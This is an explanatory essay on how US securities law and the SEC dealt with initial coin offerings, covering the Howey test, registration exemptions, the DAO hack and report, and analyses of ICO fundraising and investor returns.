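# How securities regulators handled the initial coin offering boom, and what carries over to AI claims and AI investment

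## Token sales and the securities law that applied to them

An initial coin offering (ICO) is a public sale of new digital tokens to raise money for a project. A token is a transferable unit on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. The first ICOs took place in 2013, and the method spread quickly in 2017. By October 2018, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *ICO vs. IPO* (2019), more than 3,000 firms had raised over $21 billion this way, mostly for products that did not yet exist. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the sale and trading of shares, bonds and other investments, was mainly responsible for policing these sales. Congress passed no special law for ICOs during the boom, so the SEC applied a 1933 statute and a 1946 Supreme Court test. The same body of law governs what companies tell investors about artificial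 intelligence, and the SEC has brought cases over false AI claims since 2024.

### From white paper to exchange

An ICO usually began with a white paper, in which the issuer described its project and made its promises. According to the economist Franklin Allen, promoters typically publish the paper, take questions from possible buyers about the technology and the business, and then hold an initial sale. No rule fixed what the paper had to contain. The law firm Skadden observed in *SEC Issues Guidance on Regulation of Initial Coin Offerings* (2017) that some issuers disclosed more than others about risks and terms. *The ICO Phenomenon and Its Relationships with Ethereum Smart Contract Environment* (Fenu, Marchesi and colleagues, 2018) covers the 1,387 offerings listed on the rating site icobench.com at the end of 2017. The typical team had seven or eight people, including advisers. Some teams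 had only business and marketing staff, who planned to hire programmers if the sale succeeded.

The issuer also had to decide how many tokens to create and who would get them. *Blockchain based Decentralized Applications* (2020), a guide for developers, lists the usual parts of such a plan: the maximum number of tokens, the number for sale, the founders' share and the number the issuer locks away for later.

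Next, the issuer wrote the plan into a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Trautman and Molesky (2019), in *A Primer for Blockchain*, explain that such a program can act as an escrow agent, holding one side's payment until the other side delivers, without a third party. They also warn that nobody can edit a contract once it is on the blockchain, so to fix a bug, developers have to write a new contract and move all the data to it. Most issuers used Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. Fenu and colleagues found that 1,082 of the 1,387 offerings they studied were there. At least 787 followed ERC-20, a 2015 standard that sets common rules for transferring a token and reading balances. Free versions of the ERC-20 code were easy to find, so making a new token took little more than copying a contract and changing a few values.

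Buyers paid mostly in ether or bitcoin. Suppose a project offers 1,000 tokens per ether and sets a minimum sale of 5,000 ether, known as the soft cap. A buyer sends 2 ether to the contract, which checks that the deposit meets the rules and credits the buyer's address with 2,000 tokens once the sale has reached its minimum. *Integrated Model-Driven Engineering of Blockchain Applications for Business Processes and Asset Management* (2020) describes a tool that generates such contracts. Code could protect buyers further. One design in *Interactive coin offerings* (2019) gives early buyers a discount and could let them take their money back during the first 20 days of a 30-day sale. But issuers chose their own rules, and Fenu and colleagues found many sales that went ahead after missing their minimum.

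After the sale, the contract kept a list of addresses and balances, and whoever held the private key to an address (in effect its password) could transfer the tokens held there. The issuer could then list the token on an exchange, a website where people trade cryptocurrencies for one another or for ordinary money. Buyers hoped to sell there at a profit long before the product was ready, and Fenu and colleagues name this as one of the main attractions of ICOs. Such a profit was far from certain, since only 215 of the 712 completed sales they analysed had a token with price data on coinmarketcap.com, a leading price-tracking site.

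The smart contract therefore handled the swap of ether for tokens, and a buyer could rely on it without trusting anybody. But the developers' commitment to build the product was still a promise in a white paper, and no code could make them keep it.

A company that sells shares to the American public for the first time hires an underwriter, normally an investment bank, which looks into the company, helps set the price and finds buyers. The company also publishes independently audited accounts. Buyers get a piece of the company, with a claim on its profits and usually a vote. ICO buyers mostly got none of this, though the CLS Blue Sky Blog mentions tokens with dividend and voting rights alongside tokens that gave only access to a future service. Anyone in the world with cryptocurrency and an internet connection could buy. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* of July 2017 described the problems this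 created for victims of fraud. Banks often had no part in the payment, which made the money hard to trace. The exchange might be overseas, no central body kept records of users, and officials might struggle to freeze the funds.

### Disclosure and registration

Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933, after the stock market crash of 1929. Several states already had laws that let officials refuse offerings they thought unfair to buyers. The federal Act instead requires sellers to disclose the important facts and leaves buyers to judge the offering. A company may lawfully sell shares in a hopeless business if it discloses the business's condition. The SEC states in its summary of the Act that it does not evaluate the merits of an offering or decide whether a security is a "good" investment.

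Registration requires a company to disclose facts about itself and its security before selling. The company files a description of its business and property, a description of the security, information about its managers, and financial statements certified by independent accountants. The filing soon becomes public, SEC staff may examine it and ask for changes, and no sale can go through until the registration takes effect. If the filing contains a material error or omission, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important, buyers can sue the company, its directors, its underwriters and its auditors. The company has almost no defence, even if the mistake was honest.

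Supporters of this system argue that it can work even if not every small investor reads the filing. The Congressional Research Service's *SEC Securities Disclosure* (2024) explains that disclosure is supposed to help markets price risk and to deter fraud. If enough professionals read the document, the price should reflect its contents, and everyone else buys at that price. Critics object to the cost, which weighs most on small firms, and to the length of the documents. Walmart's 1970 prospectus had fewer than 30 pages, while Airbnb's 2020 prospectus had more than 400.

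ICOs were a rough trial of letting sellers disclose whatever they liked. *What Is the Proper Disclosure for an ICO* found "alarming lapses in information sharing with investors", along with fraud and failing firms. It is less clear how much a standard registration would have told buyers. The audited accounts of a six-month-old software project show little beyond a bank balance. A token buyer needed to know what code existed, whether the people on the team page were real, how many tokens the founders had kept and who could spend the ether raised. A registration form designed for established companies covers only some of that.

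### The exemptions

Not every sale needs registration. An exemption is a route for selling securities without it, under limits on buyers, sums or resale. A chart that the SEC (2017) published in the year of the boom gives the terms that an ICO issuer would have faced on the main routes:

| Route | Most an issuer could raise in 12 months | Who could buy | Resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation D, Rule 506(b) | No limit | Accredited investors and up to 35 financially sophisticated others; no public advertising | Restricted |
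| Regulation D, Rule 506(c) | No limit | Accredited investors only, after the issuer had checked their status; advertising allowed | Restricted |
| Regulation Crowdfunding | $1.07 million | Anyone, up to a sum that depended on income and wealth, through a registered online platform | Limited for 12 months |
| Regulation A, Tier 2 | $50 million | Anyone, with caps on what non-accredited investors could put in | Free |

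The caps have since risen to $5 million for crowdfunding and $75 million for Regulation A, according to the SEC's *Exempt Offerings* (2024). The chart leaves out Regulation S, under which an issuer need not register if it sells outside the United States and does not aim its marketing at Americans.

An individual qualifies as an accredited investor mainly by having an income above $200,000 a year or more than $1 million in wealth, not counting their home. Accredited investors may buy unregistered securities because the law presumes they can "fend for themselves", a phrase that *Financial Contracting With the Crowd*, a law-journal article on how start-ups raise money, uses. Wealth is a crude proxy for knowledge, since someone who got rich from an early bet on bitcoin would have qualified regardless of what they knew about investing.

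An issuer could fit an ICO into one of these routes. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, said so in *Statement on Cryptocurrencies and Initial Coin Offerings* in December 2017, and added that no ICO had yet registered. But the routes suited ICOs poorly. The appeal of an ICO was that anyone could buy tokens and trade them soon afterwards, while Regulation D shut out the general public and slowed resale. Regulation A, which an SEC guide for small companies likens to a "mini-IPO", allowed public sales and quick resale, but Tier 2 required audited accounts and was open only to issuers in the United States and Canada. Crowdfunding also excluded foreign issuers, and its cap was small. An issuer who relied on Regulation S had to keep Americans out of a sale that anyone with a blockchain address could join. The SEC has recently moved to loosen these terms. In August 2026 it began writing rules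 to let crypto firms raise money without full registration, as Volkova (2026) reported in *SEC proposes rules to ease crypto fundraising*, and in September the SEC (2026) asked for comment on an exam that would qualify people as accredited investors regardless of their wealth.

### The orange groves

These duties apply only to securities. The 1933 Act defines "security" with a long list that includes shares, bonds, notes and "investment contract", a term it does not define. The Justice Department's brief in a later case, *SEC v. Edwards*, cites the Supreme Court's view that Congress wanted the law to cover investments of every kind, whatever their form or label.

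The U.S. Supreme Court defined "investment contract" in *S. E. C. v. Howey Co* (1946). The Howey company planted about 500 acres of citrus trees a year in Florida, kept half and sold the other half to the public in small plots. It also offered buyers a contract for a sister company to tend the trees and to pick and sell the fruit. Buyers could hire another company or none, but 85% of the acreage sold over three years came with the service contract. Howey had not registered the offering, and the SEC sued to stop the sales. The SEC lost in two lower courts but won in the Supreme Court.

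Under the Howey test, a transaction is an investment contract if a person invests money in a common enterprise and expects profits from the efforts of others. ICO buyers put in ether, but the SEC treats payment in cryptocurrency as an investment of money.

The common enterprise was the grove as a whole. Thirty-one of the 42 buyers in the record held an average of 1.33 acres each, in narrow, unfenced strips that nobody could have farmed economically alone. The company pooled all the fruit, and an owner had no right to particular oranges, only to a share of the net profits. An ICO similarly pooled buyers' ether in one fund for one project, and every holder's token gained or lost value with the project.

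The expectation of profit came from the sales talk. Howey's salesmen cited a 20% profit for the 1943–44 season and forecast 10% a year over ten years. The buyers did not want to live on the land or farm it. Clayton said a token that works like a membership in a book-of-the-month club may fall outside securities law, because the holder wants the books. He thought many ICOs were more like a stake in a publishing house that had no building, authors or books yet, and that promoters made the tokens look even more like securities by advertising the chance to resell them.

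The profits also had to come from other people's work. Howey's customers were mostly business and professional people from outside Florida who did not know how to grow citrus. The service company had 75 tractors and tended the groves under ten-year leases that buyers could not cancel. In 1946 the Court wrote that profits must come "solely" from the efforts of others. Later courts read that word less strictly, and Clayton's wording is "the entrepreneurial or managerial efforts of others", so a token holder who occasionally votes or does small tasks on the network can still be an investor.

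The Court added that the legal labels on the paperwork do not matter, and that it does not matter whether the buyer gets something with a value of its own, such as orange-growing land. Both points later hurt token issuers. Skadden reported in August 2017 that most issuers still denied selling securities, commonly arguing that they were selling utility tokens, which are a means of using a product. A month earlier, the SEC (2017) had applied the test to The DAO, an investment fund in the form of a smart contract, and concluded that its tokens were securities.

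Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented in Howey. Every buyer had inspected the land before buying, the service contract was optional, and nine of the 51 buyers declined it. Two lower courts had found that the land sale and the management agreement were separate, and he saw no reason to overrule them on the facts. Courts in the token cases seventy years later faced the same question of whether to judge an asset together with the promises around it or separately.

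### Unregistered sales and fraud

A seller can break the Securities Act in two quite different ways, and the proof for one is much easier than for the other.

Selling securities without registration or an exemption is a violation whatever the seller intended. The Supreme Court wrote in Howey that a failure to register cannot be excused even where it comes from "a bona fide mistake as to the law". The SEC has to show that the defendant offered or sold a security through interstate channels, which include the internet, and that no registration was in force. A defendant who claims an exemption has to prove it. Buyers can sue the seller within a year to get their money back, with interest.

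The SEC has to prove more in a fraud case than in a registration case. The main fraud provisions are Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 and Rule 10b-5, which the SEC wrote under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Both apply whether or not a sale is exempt from registration. The SEC usually has to show that the seller knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement. Negligence is enough under parts of Section 17(a), as the Supreme Court held in 1980, but not under Rule 10b-5.

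An honest team that sold tokens to the public, built what it had promised and never registered could therefore lose a registration case on a few undisputed documents. Proving that a team had lied in its white paper was harder, because it required establishing what the software could do when the statement was made and what the founders knew about it. White papers also consisted largely of forecasts. A failed forecast is not a lie unless the speaker did not believe it or hid facts that undercut it, and a claim such as "we will process a million transactions a second by next year" is hard to prove false before the deadline passes.

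Both kinds of case depend on whether the token sale involves a security under the Howey test. If it doesn't, the SEC has no claim, even if the white paper contains lies. Criminal prosecutors can still charge wire fraud, which covers any scheme to get money through false promises sent electronically, but they have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

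## The first token sales and the DAO report, 2013 to July 2017

### Mastercoin and Ethereum

J.R. Willett, a software engineer in Seattle, came up with the idea behind the ICO. In January 2012 he posted a paper on a bitcoin forum proposing that developers build new currencies on top of bitcoin and pay for the work by selling those currencies early. Nobody tried it for more than a year. At a bitcoin conference in San Jose in 2013, Willett said that any trustworthy team could publish a plan and a bitcoin address, and that whoever sent coins there would own a piece of the project, according to a Forbes profile excerpted in Financial Advisor.

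Willett's own project, Mastercoin, tried this that summer. By its cutoff of 1 September it had collected about 4,740 bitcoin, then worth roughly $600,000. The Mastercoin Foundation's *Mastercoin Primary Fund Ledger (BTC)*, a public spreadsheet, lists refunds to people who paid too late, $25,000 for a coding contest, $18,000 for public relations and $32.87 for a headset. Beside the last entry the bookkeeper noted that the balance was off, probably because of a badly recorded transaction. Few later issuers published as much. The fund's value depended more on bitcoin's price than on the team's work. By early December 2013 the 4,400 or so bitcoin still unspent were worth about $5 million.

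Ethereum used the same method on a larger scale. Vitalik Buterin had described the new blockchain in a white paper in late 2013, and the sale of ether opened on 22 July 2014. Under the terms in *Launching the Ether Sale* (Buterin, 2014), one bitcoin bought 2,000 ether for the first 14 days, and the rate then fell steadily to 1,337 by the end of the 42-day sale. Nobody could use or transfer the ether until the network launched, which the team expected that winter. The team had spent months on legal questions in the United States and Switzerland, and in its announcement it described ether as "a product, NOT a security or investment offering". It also said it was "not blocking the US after all".

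Ethereum's sale raised 31,591 bitcoin, then worth $18.4 million, for about 60 million ether, or roughly 31 cents each, according to Ethereum Homestead's *History of Ethereum*. While the sale was still running, the Ethereum Foundation's *Ether Sale* (2014) reported purchases ranging from 0.01 to 500 bitcoin. The Block's *The Ethereum ICO* found that the 100 largest purchasers bought more than 40% of the ether sold.

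Calling ether a product did not settle its legal status under the Howey test. Ether was meant for paying fees on the network, and it carried no share in anyone's profits. But buyers gave money to a team that had not yet finished the network, and early buyers got a discount. The SEC took no public action over the sale.

The Ethereum network went live late, on 30 July 2015. The Ethereum Foundation's *The Evolution of Ethereum* (2015) disclosed that the foundation had by then lost about $9 million by holding bitcoin while the price fell, and that money meant to cover three years of hiring had lasted less than two. The same post mentions that Augur, a prediction market built on Ethereum, had raised $4.5 million in a token sale.

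Until late 2015, each new token could work in its own way, so a wallet or exchange might need new code to handle it. In *ERC-20*, Vogelsteller and Buterin (2015) proposed a common interface. A contract that follows the standard handles transfers and balances and can report the total supply. It also lets a holder authorise another contract to withdraw up to a set number of tokens, so an exchange program can collect what the holder has agreed to sell. Software written for one such token works for all of them. The standard has no field for what the issuer has promised, and even the token's name is optional.

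### Regulators and bitcoin before The DAO

While Mastercoin was collecting its bitcoin, a federal court in Texas was deciding whether bitcoin counted as money. Trendon Shavers, known online as "pirateat40", ran Bitcoin Savings and Trust, which took bitcoin from lenders on an internet forum and promised up to 1% interest a day. Investors put in at least 700,467 bitcoin, worth about $4.6 million when they invested it. When the SEC sued, Shavers argued that no money had changed hands, so there could be no security.

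In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Shavers et al* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas held on 6 August 2013 that bitcoin was "a currency or form of money", so Shavers's investors had made an investment of money. Magistrate Judge Amos Mazzant reasoned that bitcoin could buy goods, that Shavers had himself said it could pay living expenses, and that holders could exchange it for dollars or euros. The investors also depended on Shavers's supposed expertise in bitcoin markets, which satisfied the rest of the Howey test. The investment turned out to be a Ponzi scheme, in which new deposits paid the returns of earlier investors. The SEC's *Trendon T. Shavers and Bitcoin Savings and Trust* (2014) reports a final judgment of more than $40 million, plus penalties of $150,000 each for Shavers and his company.

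The Shavers ruling came from one trial court and did not bind others. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Bitcoin Under SEC Scrutiny* points out that the security in the case was the investment scheme, not bitcoin itself. Shavers sold a promise of interest and never created a token. In June 2014 the SEC also settled with Erik Voorhees, a bitcoin entrepreneur who had sold unregistered shares in two ventures for bitcoin, but those were ordinary shares. A developer could not tell from either case whether a new token with some planned use was a security.

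### A fund run by code

The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was meant to be a venture capital fund without managers. Slock.it, a German start-up, wrote the fund's smart contract, a program of about 1,200 lines, and put it on Ethereum on 30 April 2016. Buyers sent ether to the contract and received DAO tokens. The sale raised about $150 million in 28 days. At its peak, according to lecture slides by Osterrieder (2025), the contract held 14% of all ether in existence.

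Under the fund's design, someone who wanted money for a project would write a proposal in the form of a smart contract. "Curators" chosen by Slock.it would check the proposal and decide whether to put it on an approved list. Token holders would then vote, with votes weighted by the number of tokens each held, and if the proposal passed, the program would send the ether. Holders would share any profits from the projects.

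Slock.it included a "split" function to protect minority holders, so that those who kept losing votes could leave. A holder proposed a split, waited at least seven days, and then moved their share of the ether into a new "child" fund with the same rules. The flaw was in the code for this function.

### The attack and the split of Ethereum

On 17 June 2016 an attacker used the split function to drain about 3.6 million ether, around a third of the fund's value according to *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (Morris, 2016). The function's steps were in the wrong order. When a holder called it, the program calculated the holder's share from their token balance, sent that share to the child fund, paid any rewards the holder was owed, and only then set the holder's balance to zero.

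On Ethereum, sending ether to a smart contract can run that contract's code. The attacker held DAO tokens through a contract that called the DAO's split function again when it received a reward payment. The first call had not finished, so the attacker's balance was still intact, and the DAO's code computed the same share and sent it a second time. That payment triggered a third call, and so on. *Secure-by-design smart contract based on dataflow implementations* (2023) counts up to 29 nested calls. At that depth, a holder entitled to 100 ether could move 2,900 in a single transaction.

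The developer Lefteris Karapetsas wrote a fix that moved one line of code so that the contract recorded each payment before making it. According to *Open-World Assertion Checking for Smart Contracts via Game Semantics* (2025), banning nested calls would not have been enough by itself, because the attacker could have used the same pause to pass the tokens to a second contract and claim payment on them again.

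People had described the weakness in public before the attack. A blog post on 9 June explained this type of bug, and WithSecure Labs (2016) infer from the seven-day waiting period that the attacker had started the split by 10 June. On 12 June The DAO's developers assured holders that the fund was not at risk. On 14 June CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) reported that the bug could have let someone drain many times what they were owed. Hacking Distributed, a blog whose researchers had already called for a moratorium on the fund, reported in *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) that an earlier security audit of Ethereum had also identified the problem. Anyone could inspect the code, and some experts did, but most buyers could not judge what the experts found.

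The attacker could not spend the stolen ether at once. Buterin (2016) told users that day, in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, that it had gone into a child fund, where The DAO's rules locked it for 27 days. That left time to decide whether to undo the theft. The program had paid out as its code allowed, and smart contracts were supposed to be impossible to overrule.

The majority overruled it anyway. Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the network's software that moved The DAO's ether, including the attacker's, to a contract from which token holders could reclaim it. Such a change is called a hard fork because computers running the old software stop agreeing with those running the new. It took effect on 20 July 2016. *From Technology to Society* (2020) reports that miners, who supplied the network's computing power, had signalled support with more than 90% of that power. A minority kept using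 the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the theft still stands.

Buyers of DAO tokens got their ether back without help from a court or regulator. They were lucky that the theft involved so much of the currency, because that gave everyone on the network a reason to act.

### How the SEC applied the Howey test

The SEC's enforcement staff in New York investigated whether The DAO and the people behind it had sold unregistered securities. On 25 July 2017, thirteen months after the attack, the Commission published a report concluding that DAO tokens were investment contracts.

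The SEC easily found an investment of money. Buyers paid in ether, and the SEC cited Shavers to show that the money need not be cash. It also spent little time on the common enterprise, since all the ether went into one pool to fund projects.

To decide whether buyers expected a profit, the SEC looked at Slock.it's promotional material, which described a fund that would pay for projects and share the profits with token holders. Holders could also resell their tokens on exchanges. The SEC concluded that a reasonable buyer would have been motivated at least in part by the prospect of a return.

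The argument was harder to make on the efforts of others. The DAO was sold on the promise that it had no managers and that token holders made the decisions. Courts have generally held that partners who actually run a business together do not need the protection of securities law, because they can look after themselves. If the token holders ran the fund, its profits came from their own efforts.

The SEC first cited what Slock.it and the curators did. Slock.it's founders wrote the code and the white paper, ran the website and online forums, and presented themselves as experts. They chose the curators and told buyers they expected to submit the first big proposal. The curators decided which proposals reached a vote and in what order, and they could halve the share of tokens needed for a quorum. The founders stepped in when the code was attacked.

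The SEC then gave two reasons why the holders' votes did not amount to control. Holders could vote only on proposals that the curators had cleared, and the clearing process did not ensure that holders had enough information to judge them. Holders were also scattered and used pseudonyms, so they could not easily find one another and act together. The forums did not solve this, because there were thousands of holders and anybody could post. The SEC noted that holders had been unable to respond to the attack without help from Slock.it and others. In its view, their votes were like those of shareholders in a large company, who can vote but still depend on the management.

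This reasoning is convincing for The DAO, mainly because of the curators. The case would have been closer if any proposal could have gone to a vote, or if a few dozen well-informed holders had owned most of the tokens. The SEC's second reason applies more widely, since almost every public token sale has scattered and pseudonymous buyers. The SEC gave no threshold at which voting rights would become real control.

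### A report without charges

The SEC published its conclusions under Section 21(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which lets it investigate possible violations and release what it learns without suing anyone. The SEC said only that it had decided against charges "in light of the facts and circumstances". The Fordham Journal of Corporate & Financial Law attributes the decision to the return of the money and to The DAO never having funded a project. The journal also writes that Slock.it broke the law, but the SEC expressly declined to find any violations.

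Because the SEC issued a report instead of bringing a case, no defendant argued the other side and no judge reviewed the reasoning. Courts in later token cases could find the report persuasive, but they did not have to follow it. The report did let the SEC quickly state a position on a whole market, without litigating for years against a foreign start-up whose customers had already recovered their ether. It also gave later issuers fair warning, so they would find it hard to plead ignorance.

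It was now reasonably clear that an organisation made of code, with no legal form, could issue securities and had to register them or find an exemption. Calling The DAO's sale crowdfunding did not exempt it, because The DAO was not a registered broker or funding portal. Exchanges that traded tokens that were securities also had to register unless an exemption covered them, which mattered a great deal for ICOs because quick resale was much of their appeal.

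Lawyers saw immediately that the report left much unsettled. Davis Polk's *SEC Confirms Some Initial Coin Offerings Are Illegal* said the Howey test was "easily met" on The DAO's facts, so the report gave little guidance on harder cases. The day after its release, Debevoise's *SEC Enforcement Provides Clarity on When a Blockchain Token Is a Security* (2017) told clients that the report appeared to confirm that some tokens were not securities. Carlton Fields' *The SEC Addresses Initial Coin Offerings* summed up the agency's answer to whether tokens could be securities as "Maybe".

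The report's biggest gap was utility tokens. The DAO was an investment fund, and nobody bought its tokens to use a product, so a project selling tokens for future file storage or computing time could still believe, or claim to believe, that the report did not apply to it. The SEC also treated ether only as the means of payment. It did not address whether the 2014 sale of ether had been a securities offering, or whether a token sold as a security could stop being one once its network worked. The law firm Fried Frank noted in *Fried Frank Discusses Coin Offerings* (2017), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that the SEC had left undecided whether The DAO was also an investment company, a type of fund with stricter rules. The report offered nothing to issuers who had already sold tokens and wanted to put things right. The fund lawyer Mallon (2017), in *SEC Issues Cryptocurrency/Digital Asset/ICO Report*,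 expected many people to think that the agency had missed a chance to give the industry fuller guidance and some leniency.

### Prudent or late

The regulatory lag, the time between a sale and the first official action on it, was about fourteen months for The DAO. The SEC first said publicly how the law applied to token sales almost four years after the Mastercoin sale.

Marco Dell'Erba, then a fellow at New York University School of Law, defends this pace in *How the Regulation of Initial Coin Offerings Shifted from Inactivity*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He sees it as a deliberate policy of "do no harm", the approach the Clinton administration took to the internet in the 1990s. Christopher Giancarlo of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, recommended the same approach for blockchain in 2016. In Dell'Erba's view, the SEC let the technology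 develop, explained the law in July 2017 and only then moved step by step to penalties. He argues that this did not hurt the industry, because the United States still hosted more ICO projects than any other country, 16.9% of the total, and American investment was higher in the first half of 2018 than in all of 2017.

Those figures suggest that the SEC did not drive the business away, but they fit equally well with issuers ignoring its warning. Fried Frank cites a New York Times report that prices of recently sold tokens dropped sharply after the SEC spoke, but that 46 new offerings had been announced since then and another 204 were moving towards a sale. The market had already taken off in the first half of 2017, and ICOs raised about $2 billion in the first nine months.

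It is also hard to see why the SEC needed the extra year. The Howey test was seventy years old, the Texas court had dealt with bitcoin in 2013, and The DAO had advertised itself as a fund that would earn its holders a return. If the case was as easy as Davis Polk thought, the agency could have said so in the autumn of 2016, before most of the money arrived. A full investigation takes time, but a short warning does not require one. The SEC's staff issued a brief joint statement alongside the report, and could have issued a similar one a year earlier with little effort.

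The argument for waiting is somewhat persuasive for 2014 and 2015, when sales were few and a hasty rule might have caught projects like Ethereum that went on to build what they had promised. It is much weaker after June 2016. It is less certain that an earlier statement would have changed many issuers' behaviour, given how many went ahead after the report came out in July 2017. They had read that a $150 million unregistered sale could end without a charge or a fine. The SEC contacted one issuer on 24 August 2017, while its sale was still under way, according to Dechert's *SEC Focuses on Initial Coin Offerings* (2017).

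## Money raised and what buyers got, 2017 and 2018

### How much money came in

Most of the money in the ICO boom was raised after the SEC published its report on The DAO. Lyandres, Palazzo and Rabetti (2020), in *ICO Success and Post-ICO Performance*, put the total for 2016 to 2019 at $35 billion. Close to $20 billion of it came in the ten months from September 2017 to June 2018, when more than 100 projects a month were raising money. Monthly fundraising peaked at almost $6 billion in June 2018, but $4.2 billion of that went to one blockchain project, EOS.

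Estimates of the number of ICOs and the money they raised vary widely by source. By one count, 46 ICOs raised under $100 million in total in 2016, and 235 raised over $3.7 billion in 2017. Benedetti and Kostovetsky (2018), in *Digital Tulips*, counted 74 offerings in 2016 and more than 1,000 in 2017. CryptoGlobe's *Boston College Research Suggests Average ICO Investor Rakes in 82% Profit* (2018) gives a total of $6.6 billion for 2017. Finadium reports over $13 billion from more than 750 ICOs between April 2014 and May 2018. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Disclosure and Information Intermediaries Strengthen the Credibility of Initial Coin Offerings* (2022) gives $27 billion up to March 2022, which is less than Lyandres and colleagues found for a period ending two years earlier.

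Some of the gap comes from what each count included. Most of the numbers come from trackers, which were websites that listed token sales for prospective buyers. A list could include planned sales, completed sales or only those that raised money. Lyandres and colleagues combined 11 trackers with eight other sources and found 7,514 projects. They had usable data on 5,376, of which only 2,442 had raised any money. ICObench, one of the most popular trackers, covered about half of all projects. Early sales were the easiest to miss. Benedetti and Kostovetsky searched by hand for sales before 2017 and found 96, half of which were on none of their five trackers.

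Trackers also disagreed about individual sales. Five of them gave the amount raised by a project called Blocklancer as $258,850, $300,000, $4.42 million, $5.48 million and $10 million. Issuers paid trackers for sending visitors to the issuers' websites, so trackers had little reason to correct an entry once the sale was over.

The exchange rate matters too, because buyers paid in ether or bitcoin. Ether cost around $300 at the start of November 2017 and more than $700 at the end of December, so a sale that took in 10,000 ether in early November could count as about $3 million or more than $7 million, depending on the day of conversion. Dating is also a problem for EOS, which sold tokens for almost a year. Lyandres and colleagues put the whole sum in the month the sale ended. Even by the lowest of the 2017 totals, the money raised grew more than 35-fold in a year.

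Few projects raised nearly as much as EOS. According to Lyandres and colleagues, ICOs that raised money took in $13 million on average, with a median of less than $4 million.

### Who bought, and at what price

Fahlenbrach and Frattaroli, in *ICO investors*, found an average of 4,700 contributors in each successful sale. The median contributor put in a small sum, and many sold their tokens before the product existed. In Benedetti and Kostovetsky's sample, the median token cost $0.30, and tokens with lower prices tended to gain more once trading began. Benedetti and Kostovetsky suspect that some buyers mistook a low unit price for a bargain. The unit price doesn't indicate a token's value, since an issuer can create ten times as many tokens and charge a tenth as much for each.

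Many issuers held a presale, where large or favoured investors bought tokens at a substantial discount before the public sale opened. Benedetti and Kostovetsky found presales in 1% of ICOs completed before July 2017, 29% in the second half of that year and 57% in early 2018. Prices usually rose in steps during the public sale as well. Fahlenbrach and Frattaroli found that large presale investors sold part of their tokens shortly after the ICO. Most ICOs had no lockup, the agreement insiders normally make not to sell for some months after a company first sells shares to the public.

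Suppose a fund pays $0.60 for a token in the presale, the public pays $1.00, and the token opens on an exchange at $0.80. The fund is up by a third and the public buyer is down by a fifth. If the fund then sells, its selling pushes the price down further. A company that registers shares with the SEC has to disclose when its insiders paid much less than the public is being asked to pay, but an ICO issuer could leave this out.

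Lyandres and colleagues found that projects which had raised money in a presale later raised more from the public than other projects, even excluding the presale money. Small buyers apparently took the presale as an endorsement. This was a weak endorsement, because presale buyers had paid less and could sell sooner.

Buyers could not rely on the stated size of a sale either. Bancor, which raised $153 million, kept accepting money after reaching its published maximum.

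### Average returns and typical returns

The most optimistic study of returns is Benedetti and Kostovetsky's. They compared the ICO price with the opening price on the first trading day for 416 tokens that reached an exchange within 60 days. The average gain was 179% over an average wait of 16 days.

That figure leaves out tokens that never reached an exchange. When the researchers added 471 ICOs that had raised money but had not listed in time, and counted each as a total loss, the average gain dropped to 31%. The gain was 90% when they weighted each ICO by the money it had raised, because the projects that failed to list were mostly small. The weighted gain was 82% in bitcoin instead of dollars, which is the figure that headlines reported. Adding another 732 ICOs that had reported no money raised produced an average loss of 28%, but the researchers considered this unrealistic, since many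 of those sales had refunded their buyers or never taken place.

Benedetti and Kostovetsky concluded that ICO buyers were well paid for taking large risks and were shrewd enough to give little money to scams. They warned regulators not to "throw out the baby with the bathwater".

The paper's data stopped in April 2018, though, a few months after cryptocurrency prices had peaked. Its one-year returns cover only 80 tokens, all of which had started trading by the spring of 2017 and so caught most of the rise. Returns also varied widely around the averages. Across the 523 listed tokens with a known sale price, the mean gain to the first opening price was 246% and the median was 21%. One token in ten lost at least two thirds of its value before the first trade.

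Lyandres and colleagues followed more tokens for longer, and the gap between mean and median is even wider in their figures:

| Period | Mean return | Median return |
|---|---|---|
| ICO price to first opening price, listed tokens only | +384% | +46% |
| The same, counting unlisted tokens as total losses | +100% | −100% |
| First day's close to 30 days later | −3% | −30% |
| First day's close to 90 days later | 0% | −48% |
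| First day's close to 180 days later | −7% | −70% |
| First day's close to 365 days later | −38% | −85% |

The means are this far above the medians even though the researchers capped the most extreme 5% of returns at each end. After a year, 84% of tokens were below their first-day price. *The Role of Disclosure in the Unregulated Crypto Market* (Bourveau, De George and colleagues, 2018) also found that early gains disappeared within 30 days of the ICO, and attributes this to hype. Benedetti and Kostovetsky, however, had found that prices rose a further 67% on average in the first 30 days of trading. The results probably differ because Benedetti and Kostovetsky covered a different period and used averages, which a few tokens with very large gains can pull up.

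### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, ten projects each sell tokens at $1. Six of the ten tokens never reach an exchange, close to the 59% that Lyandres and colleagues found among ICOs that had raised money. The other four open at $0.50, $1.20, $1.80 and $16.50.

A website that tracks only traded tokens would show an average opening price of $5, a gain of 400%. The median price of the four traded tokens is $1.50, a gain of 50%. If the six untraded tokens count as worthless, the average over all ten is $2, a gain of 100%, and the median buyer has lost everything. The prices are invented, but the results are very close to the first two rows of the table.

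An investor who put $100 into each of the ten projects would have turned $1,000 into $2,000, but $1,650 of that would have come from a single token. Someone who picked just one project at random had a 70% chance of losing money, including a 60% chance of losing everything.

Suppose a person reads about the 400% average and buys a typical listed token on the exchange for $1.50 at the end of the first day. If the token follows the median path in the table, it is worth 22 cents a year later. The early buyer who sold at $1.50 made a 50-cent profit only because somebody else was willing to pay that price. Both findings can therefore be true, because ICO buyers who sold at the opening did well on average, while most people who bought from them did badly.

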